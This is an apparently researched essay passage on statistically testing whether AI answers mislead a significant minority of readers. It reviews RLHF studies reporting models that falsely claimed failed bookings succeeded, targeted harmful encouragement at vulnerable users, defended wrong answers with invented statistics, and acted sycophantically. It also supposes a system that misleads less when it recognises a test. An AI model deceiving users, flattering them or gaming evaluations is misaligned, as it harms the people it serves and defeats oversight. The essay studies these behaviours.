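To show that a text is safe, an evaluator has to show that the share of readers it misleads is below the threshold. If a text misleads 10 percent of its audience, the chance that it misleads none of 29 randomly chosen readers is 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent. So if none of the 29 is misled, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 10 percent. For a threshold of 2 percent, she needs 149 readers, none of them misled.

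With more readers, the text can pass even if a few of them take the false meaning. If 4 of 100 do, the upper limit on the true share is about 8.9 percent, so the text passes a 10 percent threshold. If 5 do, the upper limit is just over 10 percent, so it fails.

In a test of 100 readers, at least 16 have to take the false meaning to establish with 95 percent confidence that a text misleads more than 10 percent of its audience. A result between 5 and 15 does not establish whether the text is above or below that threshold, so a specification has to say what happens then. The legal answer depends on who has to prove the case. The FTC bears the burden against a seller, though it does not need 95 percent confidence. A developer who promises that its system meets a specification would presumably bear the burden itself.

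A test of 100 readers also fails some good texts. A text that misleads 5 percent of its whole audience will pass only about 44 percent of the time, and one that misleads 2 percent will pass about 95 percent.

These figures are for the misled share alone. Measuring the net misled share requires more readers, because the control group adds its own error. If Frederick had asked 200 people about the labeled bag and 200 about the unlabeled one, the difference between 41 and 21 percent would be 20 points, plus or minus about 9. The true figure could be as low as 11, which is still above a threshold of 10. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be more than 12 points, so the true figure could be below 10.

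It is even harder to show that a net misled share is low. If 21 percent of each group held the false belief, the label would have no measured effect, but the evaluator would still need about 90 people in each group to rule out a net share of 10 points, and more than 2,200 in each to rule out 2 points.

Testing within groups multiplies the required sample size. If a group makes up 2 percent of the audience, a random sample would have to include about 1,450 people to contain 29 of its members. In deVadoss's terms, the cost of a guarantee for a group is inversely proportional to the group's size. Recruiting group members directly is cheaper if the evaluator can find them.

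Testing many groups also increases the chance that at least one passes wrongly. If each of 50 groups has a 5 percent chance of passing wrongly, one or two false passes would not be surprising. The usual correction divides the 5 percent among the 50 tests, which raises the number of readers needed in each group, none of them misled, from 29 to 66. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method for medical AI that makes such a correction. One subgroup had 42 cases and no errors. At ordinary 95 percent confidence, that would put the error rate below 7 percent, but after the correction the upper limit was 21.6 percent. Under this method, a subgroup that fails gets no certificate, but the certificate for the whole population remains valid.

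A missing certificate does not show whether a group is safe or at risk. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), on measuring unfairness in small groups, recommends treating such a group as unresolved. The evaluator can collect more data, combine similar groups, adopt a rule that does not depend on statistical significance, or examine how the system reaches its decisions. She does not need 1,450 readers for the voucher, because anyone who knows how Europeans write dates can predict the mistake.

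Rewriting a text until it passes also makes it more likely that a misleading version will pass. If a wording misleads exactly 10 percent of readers, there is a 4.7 percent chance that none of 29 test readers will be misled. If a developer tries 14 equally bad wordings, each on fresh readers, the chance that at least one will pass is about 49 percent. One correction is to halve the permitted chance of a false pass with every attempt. The fifth wording would then need 62 readers, none of them misled. deVadoss points out that under such a schedule even good systems eventually stop passing.

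### When every wording misleads too many

ECM's note that its plastic would biodegrade "in some period greater than a year" misled many people too. Some facts may be hard to state without a significant minority misunderstanding them. Suppose a city collects food waste for industrial composting, and a shopping bag breaks down in the city's plant but lasts for decades in a landfill or garden compost heap. A resident asks a chatbot whether the bag is biodegradable. The shares below are invented, and the threshold is again 10 percent.

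| Answer | False reading | Net misled share |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is biodegradable." | It will be gone from a landfill within five years | 20% |
| "Not in practice." | It does not belong in the city's compost collection | 16% |
| "Yes, if you compost it." | It will break down in a garden heap | 13% |
| "Yes", then an explanation of all three cases | It will be gone from a landfill, because some people read only the first word | 11% |

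The developer should first look for more wordings, and a method from Dumouchelle and colleagues suggests how to organize the search. Their program creates each candidate plan by solving the problem for one scenario, which takes little computation, and then tests the candidates on a very large number of scenarios not used to create them. A chatbot could likewise draft each answer for one imagined reader and test the drafts on many others. The readers used for drafting should be kept separate from those used for testing, for the same reason that the 14 rewritten texts were a problem. The researchers tested the method on standard mathematical puzzles such as the knapsack problem, and nobody knows how well it would work on sentences.

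The chatbot could also ask the resident where the bag will end up. This divides the audience into smaller groups that are easier to inform, but people who already understood have to answer an extra question.

If no wording passes, the chatbot could decline to answer, which Mohandas treats as a correct outcome. His method samples a model's answers to one question until the error rate is clearly within a limit or clearly above it, or until the sampling budget runs out. It returns an answer only if the error rate is clearly within the limit. His experiment is weak evidence that this would work for limiting the share of readers misled. He used a limit of 40 percent, far above anything a court has tolerated. He also reports certifying easy questions after an average of 9.3 samples, although his own formula requires at least 17 even if every answer is correct. At a limit of 10 percent, the formula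 requires 296 correct answers in a row, about ten times the 29 needed with a fixed sample size, because it allows the evaluator to stop at any time.

The formula leaves out the harm of refusing to answer. If the control is no answer, a refusal has a net misled share of zero, even though 21 percent of residents still believe that the bag will vanish. A system that never answers satisfies the specification, so chance constraints normally accompany a goal, such as giving the most useful answer that meets the limit.

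The developer could instead choose the least harmful wording, as Craswell would. That changes the rule, because a text would then be deceptive only if a less harmful one existed. Or the developer could set the threshold according to the harm each false reading causes, as Bailey and Pertschuk proposed, with perhaps 15 percent for a claim about a shopping bag and 2 percent for one about a dangerous combination of drugs. At a threshold of 15 percent, two of the four answers pass.

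### What a proof can cover

For some software, engineers can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that such proofs do not scale to current language models and need access to a model's internal parameters, which companies often keep secret. They therefore draw prompts at random from a stated collection and calculate a range for the failure rate. They found, with 95 percent confidence, that a small model, Qwen-3 (4B), had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. The figure could differ for another collection of prompts.

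For misled shares, readers are a second unknown. A developer can replace them with simulated readers, which are language models that answer as particular people would. Because these are programs, the developer can run them on as many texts as it likes and calculate the misled share of the simulated audience as precisely as it wants. If the model of readers is simple enough, such as a table of which words suggest which beliefs to which groups, the developer could prove that no text the system writes would mislead more simulated readers than the threshold allows. How well that proof applies to people depends on how closely their misreadings match those of the simulated readers, which experiments would have to test.

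*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for connecting the two. It certifies a model's failure rate using another language model as an unreliable judge, and measures the judge's errors on a small set of cases that people have labeled. The method was tested on toxic comments, hate speech and safety data, but the arithmetic also works for readers. Suppose a simulated reader misreads an answer 40 percent of the time when the answer misleads the person being simulated, and 2 percent of the time when that person understands it. An answer that misleads 10 percent of people will then appear to mislead only 5.8 percent of simulated readers. A developer who compared 5.8 percent with the 10 percent threshold would pass an answer that should fail.

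The human data limit how accurate the correction can be. Suppose the developer has 10,000 simulated readers and 100 people, the sample sizes in the researchers' main illustration, and the answer misled 10 of the 100 people. The estimate of the 40 percent then rests on only ten people. By the researchers' formula, the text would pass only if the simulated share were below about 2.4 percent, and an answer that misled nobody would already produce a share of 2 percent. The simulated readers account for only about 1 percent of the remaining uncertainty, so adding another million of them would barely help, but adding more people would.

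Even with good human data, the test still covers only the readings on the evaluator's list, and the most damaging misunderstanding may be one that nobody thought of. deVadoss also notes that if an audit never reaches part of the audience, precision elsewhere cannot make up for it.

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose an assistant's answers normally mislead 15 percent of readers, but it recognizes 80 percent of test questions and misleads half as many readers on those. The measured share will be 9 percent, and the system will pass. deVadoss proposes choosing the sample at random from real conversations and publishing an encrypted record of the choice beforehand, so that the system cannot tell which conversations count and the auditor cannot change the selection later. To measure the share of readers misled, someone would then have to ask those users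 what they believed after reading the answer. Many would not reply, and those who did might differ from the rest.

Finally, a result applies to one version of a system and to readers at one time. deVadoss would give every certificate an expiry date and cancel it whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions. Readers change too, and a developer could learn this only by asking people again. For example, if composting programs taught most people what happens to plastic in a landfill, "Yes, this bag is biodegradable" might mislead far fewer of them than the label did in Frederick's survey.

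## Since 2024: testing AI systems on many readers

User ratings cost less to collect than surveys. A chatbot's users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer can train the next version of the model on the results. But the average rating can go up while a small group of users gets answers that mislead them.

### Ratings and a 2 percent minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. Another language model played the users in four kinds of conversation and rated each conversation. The researchers trained Llama on the ratings, ran new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

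| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | Encouraged it and left out the drawbacks |
| Booking a trip | Silence about an error that had stopped the booking | Said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking | Advice that led to a choice they enjoyed at first | Left out the harmful consequences, so that more users went ahead |
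| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Not all of this is deception in the FTC's sense. Telling a user that a failed booking succeeded is an express false claim, and leaving out a drug's dangers can mislead by omission. But agreeing with someone's politics may convey no factual claim.

At first every simulated user rewarded the bad answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so the researchers changed most of the therapy users to reward good advice. The others still rewarded encouragement, and the background notes the model saw described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the trained model encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe anyone as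 gullible.

Answers that misled everyone in this group would still fall below a 10 percent threshold for the whole audience, as the ambiguous date on the airline voucher did. But every airline customer saw the same date, while here the training produced different text for the people it would hurt. The 1983 policy's rule on targeted groups might therefore apply, although it is unclear whether a company "aims" at a group that nobody at the company chose.

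The researchers ran public safety benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but these did not detect the problem. When 2 percent of therapy users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored the same as the original. Breaking the results down by group would probably not have helped, because the model gave harmful answers only in conversations with certain cues about the user, and the benchmark prompts did not reproduce those conversations.

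Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behavior fell only slightly even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data. The model's benchmark scores still improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and it often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from saying that a failed booking had gone through, but the model began to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This question states nothing false, so a checker that looks only for false statements would pass it.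 But a user could come away believing that she had decided not to travel, when the system had failed to book her ticket.

These results show what training on ratings can do, but not how often it does so in chatbots that people use. The researchers set the rules by which simulated users rewarded bad answers. They argued that an experiment on real users would be costly and might be unethical. The largest model they tested, from Google's Gemma 2 series, had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

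Later work has studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 percent of one model's answers received the top rating after RLHF, an increase of 48 percent. In one benchmark the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Of these, paltering is the most similar to the word "biodegradable" on a plastic bag. These counts do not show how many readers the answers misled.

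*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that training on people's preferences can reinforce misconceptions that users already have. A model trained this way could make people much surer of their mistakes while the net misled share stayed close to zero, as with the "exploitively" misleading advertisements that Russo and colleagues identified.

### Wrong answers that convinced human evaluators

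*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's judgments of a model's output. The study recruited 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 students who could program. The readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

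| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Arguments like those that had convinced earlier evaluators | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions about a passage | Answers like those that chatbot users preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | Programs that passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

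After RLHF, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but they defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try.

The rise from 41.0 to 65.1 percent resembles a net misled share, with the earlier model's wrong answers to the same questions as the control. But like Jacoby's 30 percent, both figures are shares of judgments, not of readers. A 65 percent rate could mean that about two-thirds of the wrong answers fooled everyone, or that every wrong answer fooled about two-thirds of the evaluators. Under a 10 percent threshold, about a third of the wrong answers would pass in the first case and none in the second.

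The last column shows the percentage of people who did worse, which is closer to what the rule requires, but not how much worse each person did. If RLHF had changed nothing, about half would still have done worse by chance. The 90 percent figure represents only nine students.

The explanation for these results is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The program that scored its arguments was never given the passage. Under these conditions, a model can raise its score only by sounding convincing.

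Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the training runs with a newer model, giving both the model and the scoring program full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The short passages therefore cannot fully explain the earlier fall.

Micah Carroll worked on both this critique and the experiments with simulated users. He and his co-authors accept that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and write that training on user feedback has already had this effect in released systems. They doubt the evidence about training on paid evaluators' ratings. They did not repeat the human study, so its measurements still show that these evaluators accepted one set of wrong answers more often than another, but the study is weak evidence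 that ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

More recent experiments measure what people believe and do instead of having them grade answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how participants' beliefs and behavior changed when their decisions had real stakes. Measuring both is useful because a manipulative text may mislead nobody, while a plain sentence such as "Yes, this bag is biodegradable" can mislead a fifth of its readers without any manipulative technique.

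Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, found that text exploiting authority, urgency and social proof significantly changed the trust and compliance of 120 participants. This result is for the group as a whole and doesn't show what share of participants were misled. For example, an average rise of 5 points on a 100-point scale could mean that all 120 people moved by 5 points, or that six moved by 100 and the rest did not move.

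### Naming the likely reading

Testing on people takes time and money. According to *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), a federal survey costs $65,000 by one estimate, and agencies that want to collect information from ten or more people must hold a 60-day public comment period and then get approval from the White House budget office. Language models could be a cheap substitute if they read a text as people do.

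Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested whether models can name the meaning that readers are likely to take from a public message, using 2,216 messages from fact-checkers' files. One post accurately reported changes in a measure of American poverty but left out the pandemic and temporary relief programs, encouraging readers to conclude that President Trump's policies had reduced poverty and President Biden's had increased it. Only 330 of the messages misled mainly through fabrication or alteration. The most common method was to encourage a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

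Five models received each message with a short description of its context, but not the fact-checker's article. Between 84 and 97 percent of the readings they proposed fully matched the reference reading, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. The context made the task easier because it could hint at the answer. In one case it described a governor posting a credit card debt figure while criticizing Biden's economic policies, which comes close to stating what readers would conclude.

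The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled. Yi used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Averaged over the possible methods of misleading, the best score was 0.520, again from Claude Fable 5. For messages that were not misleading, the other four models scored between 0.031 and 0.184. The collection had only 63 such messages, so these scores are uncertain. Still, a developer would need a checker to recognize harmless text, since most of what a chatbot writes is harmless.

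The high scores for likely readings concern only the typical reader. Each message had one reference reading, which a language model drafted and people checked against the evidence. Yi acknowledges that these reference readings do not represent every possible reader's response. If the message were "Yes, this bag is biodegradable", the reference reading might be that the plastic breaks down naturally, and a model could match it perfectly without mentioning the people who expect the bag to be gone in five years.

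### Simulated readers who resemble one another

Arbel wanted to help judges, who often have to guess what ordinary people think. For example, in a well-known lawsuit over a television advertisement that showed a fighter jet among the prizes for collecting Pepsi points, the judge dismissed the claim because she thought no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. Arbel points out that judges are rarely the audience for such messages, and that this advertisement targeted teenagers.

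To simulate an experiment, Arbel treated each new session with a model as a separate participant, since a session has no memory of the others. Arbel randomly assigned the sessions to different versions of a scenario. Over nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced patterns from three earlier studies of people. For example, both people and models rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair.

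The models were better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters, and they exaggerated some effects and understated others. This seriously limits their use for the significant minority rule, which depends on the share of readers misled. A simulation might correctly show that a footnote reduces misreading without showing whether 8 or 14 percent of readers still misread the text. Arbel also warns that the models have a "majoritarian bent" that may marginalize minority perspectives.

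In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) measured this problem more directly by asking 500 people and 26 models for numbers on 25 legal questions, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave the amount they considered legally reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The models were asked only for the reasonable amount, and each answered every question 20 times.

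The models' answers were usually near the middle of the human range, but their spread differed significantly from the human spread on 20 of the 25 questions, mostly because the models' answers were closer together. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, most models answered 24. In the table below, the typical distance is the median distance between an answer and the group's median answer.

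| Question | People's median | Models' median | Typical distance, people | Typical distance, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 0 minutes |
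| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 8 days | 60 days |

The models' answers to the detention question varied more than people's, possibly because the models differed from one another. This variation would not help a developer, because nothing suggests that it matches the disagreements among people.

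Patel and colleagues measured how much people's opinions about amounts vary, not how much their readings of a text vary, but the risk is similar. If every simulated reader understood "biodegradable" as a scientist does, none would be misled, whereas some of Frederick's respondents were. The researchers also removed extreme answers before comparing the groups, which probably made people look more alike than they were.

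The models' answers were also somewhat more similar to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or older, and people with a college degree. If younger or less educated readers misunderstand a text more often, simulating readers with these models would understate the share of readers who are misled.

### Simulated readers who know too much

A simulated reader can also fail because it already knows the truth. A language model that has read about landfills is unlikely to believe that a bag will vanish in five years, even after reading that claim on the label. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) ran into this problem in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* while measuring what people learn from science news.

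The researchers first tested 30 undergraduates in science and engineering on 30 research topics. The students answered six questions on each topic, then read a news article, a paper's abstract or a post on X, and answered the questions again. They could always choose "I do not know". The students answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly after reading news articles, 75 percent after abstracts and 49 percent after posts.

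When the researchers asked a language model to answer directly, it was far more accurate than the students and never said it did not know. Telling it to play different kinds of students hardly made its answers more like theirs. Having it write a short summary of what it remembered and answer from the summary alone helped a little. The largest improvements came from offering "I do not know" as an option, and from having the model give a probability for each answer and then drawing one answer at random according to those probabilities.

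Soós and colleagues judged the result by how closely the simulated shares of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers matched the students' shares. This is closer to the rule than comparing averages. The "I do not know" category is also useful, because the parties in the ECM case argued at length over how to count people who gave no time. However, "incorrect" combines all the wrong answers to a question, while applying the rule requires a share for each false reading.

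Their measure of the mismatch is zero when two sets of shares are identical. It fell from 4.95 to 0.02 over all questions together, but only from 5.10 to 1.93 when measured for each question separately. The overall match is close partly because the researchers had tuned the simulator on answers from the same students.

Results for individual questions matter more here than averages, because the rule applies to individual texts. Suppose nine of ten chatbot answers mislead nobody and the tenth misleads half its readers, so that an average of 5 percent of readers are misled. A simulator that predicts 5 percent for every answer gets the average exactly right, but at a 10 percent threshold it passes the tenth answer.

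A second experiment tested the simulator on new articles by two AI news generators. The simulator correctly predicted which generator would teach people more, but it underestimated how much they would learn. One generator's articles taught people 72 percent of what they had not known, and the other's taught them 78 percent. The simulator predicted 33 and 38 percent. Its predictions for individual topics were only weakly related to what people learned, so Soós and colleagues recommend it for screening drafts, not for replacing tests on people.

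A developer could adapt the probability method to misreadings by asking a model to list several meanings readers might take from a text, with a percentage for each. This might reveal minority readings that asking for only the most likely one would miss. These experiments don't show that the percentages would be accurate, so the counts of how many readers take each meaning would still have to come from people.

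### The same briefing for personas and people

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave the same briefing to simulated readers and 749 American adults. It described persuasion techniques common in false claims and added that persuasive wording does not prove a claim false. Participants then rated how believable true and false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7.

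The researchers simulated readers with 50 personas drawn from profiles of 2,058 Americans who had answered more than 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini rated each claim as each persona would. To keep the simulated readers from knowing too much, the researchers used claims about events after October 2023, when the model's training data ended. This only partly avoids the problem.

| Change after the full briefing | Personas | People |
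|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true claims | +0.66 | About 0 |
| Average rating of false claims | −0.62 | −0.23 |
| Gap between true and false claims | +1.29 | +0.23 |

The effect on the personas' ability to tell true claims from false ones was more than five times the effect on people's, and the effect on people was too small to distinguish from chance. People did improve by 0.42 points on claims about topics unfamiliar to them. A regulator that tested a disclosure only on personas could approve one that hardly helps anyone.

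The result for the personas had a narrow 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.23 to 1.34, but the interval does not include the error from using personas in place of people. The two tests also differed in ways that could explain part of the gap. Each persona rated all 280 claims in separate sessions, while each person rated 20 claims in one sitting.

The researchers also tested a briefing that described the techniques but left out the reminder that persuasive wording does not prove a claim false. This version made GPT-4o-mini better at telling true claims from false ones, but it made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worse because Gemini became less likely to accept the true claims.

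Guo and colleagues compared averages, so their main results do not show what share of either audience was misled. The results by political party suggest that readers differed in ways the averages do not show. Without a briefing, the gap between true and false claims on unfamiliar topics was 1.20 points for Republican-leaning participants and 2.02 points for Democratic-leaning ones. The briefing seemed to help Republican-leaning participants more, but that difference could be due to chance.

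None of these researchers tested simulated readers on a consumer survey from a deception case. Frederick's survey about the "biodegradable" label would be an obvious choice, but his results have been public for years, so a model may have read them during training and could repeat them instead of predicting them. Arbel avoided this problem by using scenarios unlikely to appear in the training data. A fair test would require researchers to survey people about a new label and keep the results private until the models have answered.
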